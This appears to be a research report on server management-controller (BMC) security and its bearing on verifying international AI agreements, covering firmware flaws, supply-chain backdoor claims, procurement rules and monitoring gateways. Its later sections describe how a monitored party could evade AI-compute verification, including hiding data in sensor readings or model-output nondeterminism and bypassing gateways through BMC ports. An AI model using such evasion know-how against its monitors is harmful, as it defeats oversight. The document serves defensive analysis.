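OpenBMC had its own login bypass in 2021, when Google's security researchers discovered that specially written IPMI messages could give an attacker full control without a password. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.0. Vulners' *OSV:CVE 2021 39296* lists OpenBMC 2.9 as affected and links to an Intel advisory, so the flaw probably affected Intel's products too. OpenBMC's developers fixed it, but on 15 September 2026 Moore's company, runZero, disclosed new critical flaws in the project's IPMI code, including another login bypass and a way for users to gain extra privileges.

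OpenBMC's protocol code had a critical flaw in 2021 and another in 2026, even though the code is public and large companies depend on it. Apparently few people had looked for such flaws. By Moore's count, the 2021 flaw was the only finding researchers published about any BMC's protocol code between 2013 and his own study.

IBM patched two more flaws in its version of OpenBMC in 2026. One let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin*. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) describes the other, which was in the update process and let an administrator run arbitrary code. It isn't clear whether the flaws are in the shared project or in IBM's additions, so other companies that use OpenBMC may have them too.

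### Other makers' controllers

Cisco's controller had a flaw in 2026 that let an attacker without an account change any user's password, including an administrator's. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story*, by runZero researcher todb (2026), analyses a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 firmware that let a user gain full privileges on the BMC.

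Huawei's controllers use HiSilicon chips, so they are the clearest test of whether a server is safer with neither an American nor a Taiwanese chip design. Moore found that Huawei's openUBMC firmware has a default key that gives administrator access through SNMP, a common monitoring protocol. The key still works after an administrator resets the password, and Moore rated the risk as high.

### Which flaws a different chip removes

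| Layer | Flaw | Where it occurs | Does another chip remove it? | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Open bridges disclosed in 2019 | AST2400 and AST2500, unless firmware closes the bridges | Yes | Close the bridges in firmware |
| Firmware | AMI's Redfish login bypass of 2025 | Products with affected AMI firmware | No, if AMI's firmware stays | Patch |
| Firmware | OpenBMC's IPMI login bypass of 2021 | Products with the affected OpenBMC code | No, if that code stays | Patch |
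| Firmware | One password key for all servers | Supermicro's ATEN-based firmware | No, if the firmware stays | A separate key for each server |
| Firmware | Code execution before login | HPE iLO 4 | Only if the firmware changes too | Patch or replace |
| Firmware, same mistake by separate teams | Unsigned commands accepted | Firmware from at least three vendors | No | Patch each product, or turn off IPMI |
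| Protocol | Password hash released before login | Any BMC that follows IPMI 2.0 | No | Turn off IPMI, or use long random passwords |

The 2019 flaw is the only one a buyer can avoid just by choosing another chip. It may also affect newer ASPEED chips. Moore's DEF CON slides list the AST2600 among the chips that start with bridges enabled, but his Black Hat slides name only the two older generations.

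A buyer who changes server brands often gets a different chip and different firmware together. A company that moved from GIGABYTE servers with AMI firmware to HPE ProLiant servers would avoid both ASPEED's and AMI's flaws but take on iLO's. It would also still have the IPMI problem until it turned IPMI off.

### Why flaw counts don't rank the chips

Moore confirmed 12 findings each for Dell and H3C, 9 each for Huawei and Supermicro, and 8 for HPE. These counts depend partly on what he could open, how hard he looked and which tools he used, so HPE's lower count doesn't necessarily mean its controllers are the safest.

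He couldn't unpack Huawei's older firmware because Huawei encrypts it with a key that stays on the board. HPE's firmware isn't an ordinary Linux system, and he needed a special method to read it. So a product can have few findings because its firmware is hard to examine.

The choice of AI model also affected the results. Moore gave eight models the same part of iLO 4's firmware and tracked 12 possible weaknesses. All eight models reported six of them, but two appeared in only one model's results. A different set of models might have given him a different count for the same code.

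Factory passwords are another example. Moore recovered them for 669 servers with iLO 4, but for only one with iLO 5 and none with iLO 6. The newer controllers may be much safer, or the difference may come from the limits of his search. He tried every eight-digit password but never finished searching the longer list that includes letters, and many of the newer servers may have passwords of that kind.

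Before the study, known flaws would have let an attacker without a password into 2% of about 125,000 management devices on the public internet. Moore's new findings raised that share to 23%, though the devices themselves had not changed. Someone who compared BMCs by their published flaws in June 2026 would therefore have missed most of the danger.

Most of the findings in Dell's and Supermicro's firmware have nothing to do with the chips, so even a perfect count of flaws wouldn't show which chip is safer. Moore's results show that a server without an ASPEED chip can have critical flaws and that buyers should check its firmware just as carefully, but not that all makers are equally bad.

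Nobody seems to have published a fair security comparison of ASPEED and Nuvoton chips. Such a test would run the same version of OpenBMC on a board with each chip. Researchers would have equally good manuals for both and spend equal time on each chip's memory protection, start-up code and connections to the host.

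## 2025 and 2026: how a state can decide whether to trust an AI server

Without a fair comparison of management chips, a state can't order servers with the safest one. It has to decide how much it needs to trust the chip it gets, which depends on what it will use the servers for.

A state that buys AI servers for its own use controls the building, the staff and the network. Its main task is to keep outsiders from stealing its models or shutting down its machines.

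A state might instead want to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, such as a ban on AI training runs above a certain size. Researchers call the inspected state the prover and the inspecting state the verifier. The prover owns the servers and can work on them in private for years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a prover might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. The prover also has to worry that the verifier's equipment will steal its secrets, and both states may distrust the companies that made the servers.

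For a buyer, the danger is that a hidden function in the BMC gives an outsider the control that only the owner should have. A verifier faces a different problem, because the prover already has that control and can usually make the BMC report false readings without ASPEED's help. Even a flawless ASPEED chip would therefore give the verifier little reason to believe the BMC's readings.

Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a state that wants to stay in the agreement has to hide every violation, because the verifier needs to catch only one. But a faulty part could also cause a failed check, so the two states would have to agree beforehand how to tell an accident from cheating.

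### Who could act through the management chip

The table lists who could misuse the chip, what access they would need, and how likely a buyer would be to notice. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Who | Access needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| ASPEED, or a few of its engineers | The design files or the reference code | Low for a dormant circuit, moderate for public code |
| Taiwan's government | ASPEED's obedience to a secret order | As for ASPEED, plus the risk that an employee talks |
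| The foundry | The chip's layout or the masks used to print it | Very low for a subtle change |
| The firmware vendor | The source code or the update process | Moderate, because many customers receive the same code |
| The server maker | The factory and the signing key | Moderate if all customers get the change, low if only one does |
| The operator or an earlier user | Administrator rights or physical access | High if someone reads the flash storage, low otherwise |
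| Anyone who finds a flaw | A connection to the BMC or the host | Low during the attack, because security software rarely monitors the BMC |

ASPEED sells to manufacturers and usually can't know which server each chip will end up in. A function hidden in its design would therefore be in every customer's servers, including those of Taiwan's allies, and its discovery could ruin the company. A server maker, however, knows where it is sending a machine and can alter a single order. A state that fears being singled out should therefore worry more about the server maker than about ASPEED.

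Taiwan's government would face a similar problem, because it would have to trust ASPEED's engineers to keep a secret that could damage the island's most important export industry. There is no public sign that it has given such an order.

Other companies also have access to a chip's design before the foundry does. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes how the owner of a circuit may pass it to an outside design house, which turns it into a layout, the geometric plan for the masks. An analysis of hardware manipulation by Cyberagentur (2023), a German government agency that funds cybersecurity research, also covers assembly companies. ASPEED itself buys some of its circuit designs from other companies, such as the Arm designs for the AST2600's main processor cores.

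The most likely attacker is someone who finds an ordinary flaw. Attackers have already exploited the AMI login bypass of 2025 without help from anyone in the supply chain.

There seems to be no public evidence, at least in English, that ASPEED has ever deliberately put a backdoor in a chip or its code. The closest candidate is the set of open bridges that IBM's engineers found, but ASPEED had described the main ones in its programming guide. The lack of evidence is more reassuring for the public code, which outsiders can read, than for the circuits.

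*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) explains that buyers can rarely check the circuits of an off-the-shelf chip because it comes as a black box, with no trustworthy reference design to compare it with. The few existing tests that work without a reference design need expensive equipment and find only some kinds of hidden circuit.

### Bloomberg's report on Supermicro

On 4 October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military agents had secretly added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The alleged chips worked through the BMC and, according to Hackaday's *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018), investigators had seen them briefly contact outside computers.

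Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. Bloomberg stood by its report, citing 17 sources and more than 100 interviews. ServeTheHome gave more weight to the denials, because chief executives such as Apple's Tim Cook have a duty to speak truthfully about their companies. It also noted that three security experts named in Bloomberg's coverage had reservations about how Bloomberg presented the story.

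Some of the technical details were hard to believe. The board Bloomberg had pictured used ASPEED's AST2400, and ServeTheHome photographed a Supermicro board with the same generation of BMC. The alleged chip would have had to fit a processor, memory and networking into a package smaller than any chip with a readable label in ServeTheHome's photograph.

A simpler implant, placed on the wires between the BMC and its flash chip, is easier to imagine. It could change the firmware's code on its way to the BMC. *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, on the Cambridge University security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explained that the BMC can install the host's operating system and can therefore interfere with how the host starts. NCC Group's *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* pointed out that ASPEED's chips had no secure boot at the time, so an attacker could have rewritten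 the BMC's firmware without an implant. An auditor could discover rewritten firmware by removing the flash chip and comparing its contents with the original. The same check would miss the implant, because the contents of the flash chip would be unchanged.

Supermicro responded that it tests each board repeatedly against the design, and that no single employee, team or contractor has unrestricted access to the complete design. Such controls make an extra part less likely to get through, but Supermicro is describing its own factory. In December 2018 the company announced that an outside investigation had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg published another report on the subject in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

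Eclypsium's Cloudborne experiment brought attention back to Bloomberg's story in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* conceded that the experiment didn't confirm Bloomberg's claim, but treated the experiment as evidence that someone could plant a backdoor in Supermicro's BMC firmware undetected. An attacker with access to the boards would therefore have had little need for a special chip.

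Hackaday noted that added hardware leaves physical evidence. Independent laboratories could have confirmed the claim by examining one altered board. Eight years later, nobody has publicly produced one, although the report described such boards at many companies. The central claim is therefore probably wrong, though an intelligence agency with an altered board might have kept it secret.

### China's questions about the H20

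On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI accelerator Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. Washington had only just agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the chip there. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and said US experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips as mature.

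Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs also have no "kill switches", and argued against adding any because criminals could find and use them.

Nvidia didn't publish the H20's design. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the chip, though the regulator hadn't published a technical finding. Nvidia could have offered a private inspection, but it would have had to show its most valuable designs to a government that supports its competitors. Even then, inspectors who found nothing could have said they needed more time.

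Nvidia could not have proved its denial with any single piece of evidence, whereas one altered board would have proved Bloomberg's accusation. Governments and companies also had interests in the H20 dispute that had little to do with security. China wants its companies to buy domestic accelerators, and Nvidia wants to sell its own.

The servers that house such accelerators do have a documented remote off switch, the BMC. A Chinese data centre that feared an American shutdown would have had good reason to check who could reach its management network and who could sign its BMC firmware, regardless of what was inside the H20.

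### What a joint inspection would need

ASPEED's market share makes its chips an attractive target. An intelligence agency that found a flaw in the AST2600 could use it against servers in many countries, while a flaw in a rarely used chip would hardly be worth the effort of finding.

ASPEED's large market share means that rival states have few designs to examine. American and Chinese companies have both used ASPEED chips, so their governments could inspect the same design, and each would learn something about its own servers as well as its rival's. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) similarly suggested that AI chip designers use open-source roots of trust, so that verifiers who don't trust the designers can check for backdoors. The AST2700 already has an open-source root of trust, Caliptra, but it is only one part of the BMC chip.

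An inspection of the whole AST2600 would require three kinds of material:

- **Design files.** ASPEED would have to hand over the description of the chip's logic and the layout, and its suppliers would have to agree to show the circuits that ASPEED licensed from them. Inspectors could then look for undocumented routes into the BMC's memory. But they might take a deliberate weakness for a mistake, or miss it among the many legitimate functions.
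- **Sampled chips.** Inspectors would pick chips at random from warehouses and servers, photograph them layer by layer, and compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chips. It also misses some alterations, because researchers have built hidden functions by changing only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Such a change adds no circuits and leaves the layout as it was. Cankaya calls it nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.
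- **Reproducible firmware.** Each state would compile the same source code and get exactly the same file, bit for bit. It could then compare that file with the one on a server. For this, the firmware vendor and the server maker would have to disclose their code as well as ASPEED. The permanent start-up code is inside the chip, so inspectors would have to check it with the circuits.

Even with all this material, rival states would probably not trust the chip completely. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they failed at anything more complex than extremely simple chips. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The AST2600 is far more complex than the chips those researchers struggled with, because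 it has several processor cores, graphics and network circuits.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) also concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks by neutral third parties, with the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. A BMC is cheap, but it should be among the most strictly checked chips because it controls the whole server.

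Inspectors would also have mixed motives. A state that found a flaw could keep it secret and use it against its rival. Its own servers would have the same flaw, which gives it a reason to report it, unless it had moved its sensitive servers to another chip. China has the domestic suppliers to do this. The two states could reduce the problem by having their inspectors work in the same room and share their notes, though an inspector could still notice a flaw and leave it out of the notes.

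Joint inspection would still be useful to ordinary buyers because it could find crude alterations and honest mistakes, which are much more common than perfect backdoors.

### Verification proposals and the BMC

Most research on verifying AI agreements concentrates on the accelerators. Scher and Thiergart want confidence that no company in the chip supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, has added weaknesses. They suggest that states evaluate each other's chip designs and test finished chips. Their examples don't include a maker of management chips, but the same reasoning applies to ASPEED, AMI and the server makers, because the BMC can change the start-up settings of the machine that drives the accelerators.

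*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also discusses designers and manufacturers whom the verifier doesn't trust, especially in a US–China agreement. It warns that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the security features of leading companies. A flaw in the AI chip itself might force states to replace millions of expensive chips, which would be a much greater burden than replacing cheap management cards.

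*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, considers using such a card as the monitor. A module with a trusted "guarantee processor" would replace the ordinary management module and check whether the accelerators are following agreed rules. The management module is easy to remove and already receives information such as power use. It matters less to the accelerators' speed than most other parts, so engineers could change it with less disruption.

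The drawback is that data moving between accelerators doesn't pass through the management module, so an attacker may find it easier to feed the module false readings. For example, a prover could make a training run look like ordinary use by putting a device in front of a power sensor. Petrie and Aarne see more promise in the network card, because it handles the data that accelerators in different servers exchange during training. When they discuss the management module, they don't consider who would make its present chip or what happens to the other BMCs in the server.

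They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when at least two agree. A single dishonest manufacturer then couldn't approve a violation, but the third processor adds another supplier who might try to sabotage the machine. All three could also agree on a false reading if they relied on the same sensor.

Cankaya wants researchers to give up on building processors that two rivals both trust, at least as a priority. The alternative is to measure the data centre from outside. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway through which all data entering and leaving would have to pass. It works like this:

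1. The gateway overwrites parts of each message's header where the prover could hide information. Where it needs random numbers, both states contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.
2. It holds the messages briefly and sends them out on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between messages could also carry a code.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only these to the verifier. A passive glass splitter gives the prover a copy of the same light signal, so the prover can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
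4. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to a secure facility and show that its declared computations produce the same results.

The last step works because random samples catch widespread cheating quickly. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however large the data centre is.

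The gateway doesn't depend on a trustworthy BMC, but the BMC's management port could provide a way around it, because the port is a second network connection and the system only works if every connection goes through a gateway. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit the data flow between groups of accelerators has the same weakness. In their example, each group has 128 accelerators, with fast connections inside the group and slow ones outside. The slow connections are enough for answering text questions but not for training a large model across groups. With eight accelerators per server, each group has 16 main BMCs. If each BMC has a one-gigabit-per-second port, inspectors who overlooked these ports would leave up to 16 gigabits per second unmonitored.

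The BMC's normal reports are another problem because the verifier can't recompute past sensor readings the way it can recompute an AI model's output. Cankaya and colleagues list temperatures, fan speeds and power readings among the data that a prover could use to hide messages, and they would rely on the agreement's rules to limit such data.

Suppose each of 1,000 servers sends ten readings a second, and the prover can choose the last two bits of each reading. The prover could then send out 20 kilobits of hidden data per second, or about 216 megabytes a day. Sending out a one-terabyte model this way would take almost 13 years, but a short report on a secret experiment would take well under a minute. If the rules allowed only ten readings a minute from each server, the limit would fall to 3.6 megabytes a day.

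Nobody has yet tested the whole gateway on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave securing the building to others, although a prover might also send signals by radio, heat or the power lines.

### The 2023 guidance and the purchasing rules

In June 2023, the NSA (2023) and CISA published guidance on protecting BMCs from outside attackers. According to the NSA, an intruder in the BMC can disable the host's TPM and secure boot, manipulate data on attached storage, and spread malicious code across a network. The agencies recommended stronger passwords and settings, updates, monitoring of the firmware's integrity, and a separate virtual network for BMCs. SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* lists the individual measures, which also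 cover unused BMCs. These are easy to overlook, but they still have power and may still have their default passwords.

Following this advice protects a buyer well against most attackers but does little against a dishonest supplier, because the supplier's signed updates would pass the integrity monitoring.

The guidance was voluntary, but a day earlier CISA had issued a binding directive requiring US civilian agencies to take exposed management interfaces off the public internet, or put them behind strict access controls, within 14 days of finding them. The directive named HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC as examples of what it covered.

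In September 2023 the NSA added guidance on acceptance testing, the checks a buyer makes before using a new machine. These checks can reveal a part that differs from the maker's list, but not whether a listed part is harmless.

A US government memorandum used to require civilian agencies at the highest of four logging levels to keep complete recordings of network traffic for 72 hours. Cankaya reports that the White House budget office replaced it in May 2026 with a rule based on risk. So an agency with AI servers may have to decide for itself whether to record its management network.

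Purchasing laws affect BMCs mostly through bans on particular companies:

| Rule | What it does | Effect on management chips |
|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2019, section 889 | Bars federal agencies from buying systems that depend on equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese companies | Very probably excludes Huawei's BMCs |
| US defence act for 2023, section 5949 | From December 2027, restricts federal purchases of electronics with chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC | Would affect a BMC made by SMIC, or a CXMT memory chip beside any BMC |
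| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws from September 2026 and meet wider security duties from December 2027 | Covers servers and their firmware, whoever designed the chip |

Neither American law bans ASPEED chips made by TSMC. An agency could comply with both laws by accepting its supplier's assurances, without learning which BMC is in the server. The European law is more useful against ordinary flaws, because it requires manufacturers to handle them throughout a product's support period, but it exempts products made only for national security or defence. Chinese purchasing standards push government offices towards approved domestic processors, and only indirectly towards domestic BMCs.

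A ministry that wants to know more has to put its requests in the contract, because it would have much less leverage after delivery. It could ask for a list of every management controller, the firmware source code, and the right to remove chips for testing.

### A ministry buys 1,000 servers

Suppose a research ministry wants 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and expects a foreign intelligence agency to target its models. At $300,000 per server, the order costs $300 million. ASPEED's example of an H100 rack has 15 controllers. If each rack holds four servers, the order contains about 3,750 controllers.

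The ministry should isolate the management network first, because this is cheap and stops most attackers who need to reach a BMC from outside. The ministry puts the BMCs on their own switches, with no route to the internet, and lets administrators in through one guarded computer. It also blocks the BMCs' hardware addresses on the ordinary server network, because a software command can move many BMCs onto the host's network port. Isolation doesn't make a compromised BMC harmless, because malicious firmware already on it could tamper with the host and send data out through the host's own connection. A hidden circuit could also be triggered by a signal in ordinary data, such as a picture in the graphics memory that the host and BMC share.

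Next, the ministry checks the firmware. It reads each flash chip with an external device because it can't rely on the version number that a BMC reports. It compares the code with a version it compiled from source, or with the maker's published file if the maker won't release the source. At 15 minutes per controller, this takes about 940 hours, or a month for six technicians. The ministry then knows that the servers arrived with the approved code, but not whether that code has flaws, whether the circuits are sound, or what an intruder might change later. Attestation can repeat part of the check at each start, subject to the limits of any signed report.

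Sampling chips is harder to justify. The table shows the chance that a random sample from 1,000 servers includes at least one server with an altered main BMC.

| Servers with an altered BMC | Sample of 10 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The examination destroys the chips, so testing ten is realistic but testing 300 is not. Ten chips would probably reveal a change made to one server in ten, but would very likely miss an attack on a single server. If ASPEED or the foundry had altered every chip, any sample would contain the change, but the laboratory would still have to recognise it. Without ASPEED's layout, it could only compare the chips with each other, and they would all look the same. The ministry should leave this step to a national laboratory that can examine one chip design on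 behalf of many buyers.

Replacing the management module is practical if it is on a plug-in card and someone already sells a suitable alternative. This removes ASPEED's chip from the most powerful position on the main board, but the controllers on the accelerator boards, network cards and switches remain. The ministry also has to trust the new card's designer, foundry and firmware. A country with its own trustworthy chip designer might find this worthwhile for the few servers that hold its most secret models. Replacing the module in all 1,000 servers would more likely introduce new bugs from less familiar firmware.

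External measurements give the ministry evidence that doesn't come from the BMC. Electricity meters on the racks can check the BMC's power readings, and taps on the cables leaving the building can record how much data each server sends. Stealing a one-terabyte model quickly would cause a visible jump in traffic, but at one megabit per second it would take about three months and might go unnoticed among normal traffic. The taps also wouldn't reveal an intruder who only wanted to damage the servers.

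The ministry should therefore buy the servers if the maker identifies all the controllers, provides firmware that the ministry can check, and lets it read the flash chips. It should isolate the management network, check the firmware on every controller, and install taps and meters. Some risk of a hidden function in the ASPEED chip remains, but it is small compared with the risk of an unpatched flaw in the firmware. If the maker refuses these terms, the ministry should try other makers before it considers a different chip.

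### The same servers in a rival's data centre

The same five steps give much weaker results if a rival owns the servers and the ministry is the verifier.

| Step | What the verifier could learn |
|---|---|
| Isolate the management network | That no data left by this route, if inspectors can watch the cables at all times |
| Check the firmware | What was in the flash chips on the day of the inspection |
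| Sample chips | Whether the sampled chips match the design |
| Replace the module | What a trusted module reports, from sensors that the owner may have altered |
| Measure from outside | What data crossed the monitored connections, but not what stayed inside |

The owner might also reject a module from its rival, since the verifier could use a BMC it controlled to spy on the owner or switch off its servers. Measuring from outside is easier for both states to accept because the verifier receives only hashes.

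The gateway would also have a limit unrelated to the BMC, because AI models don't always give exactly the same output twice and a prover can hide information in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). At their assumed speed of 2,000 tokens per second for each GPU, 8,000 GPUs could leak up to 1.6 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in about two months. More exact records of each computation could prevent most of this leakage.

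Cankaya would like verification equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For these servers, those limits are $30 million and $3 million. A verifier should spend most of that money on taps, guards and repeated computations. It should also monitor the cable from the BMC's network port like any other, and shouldn't accept the BMC's own reports as proof.
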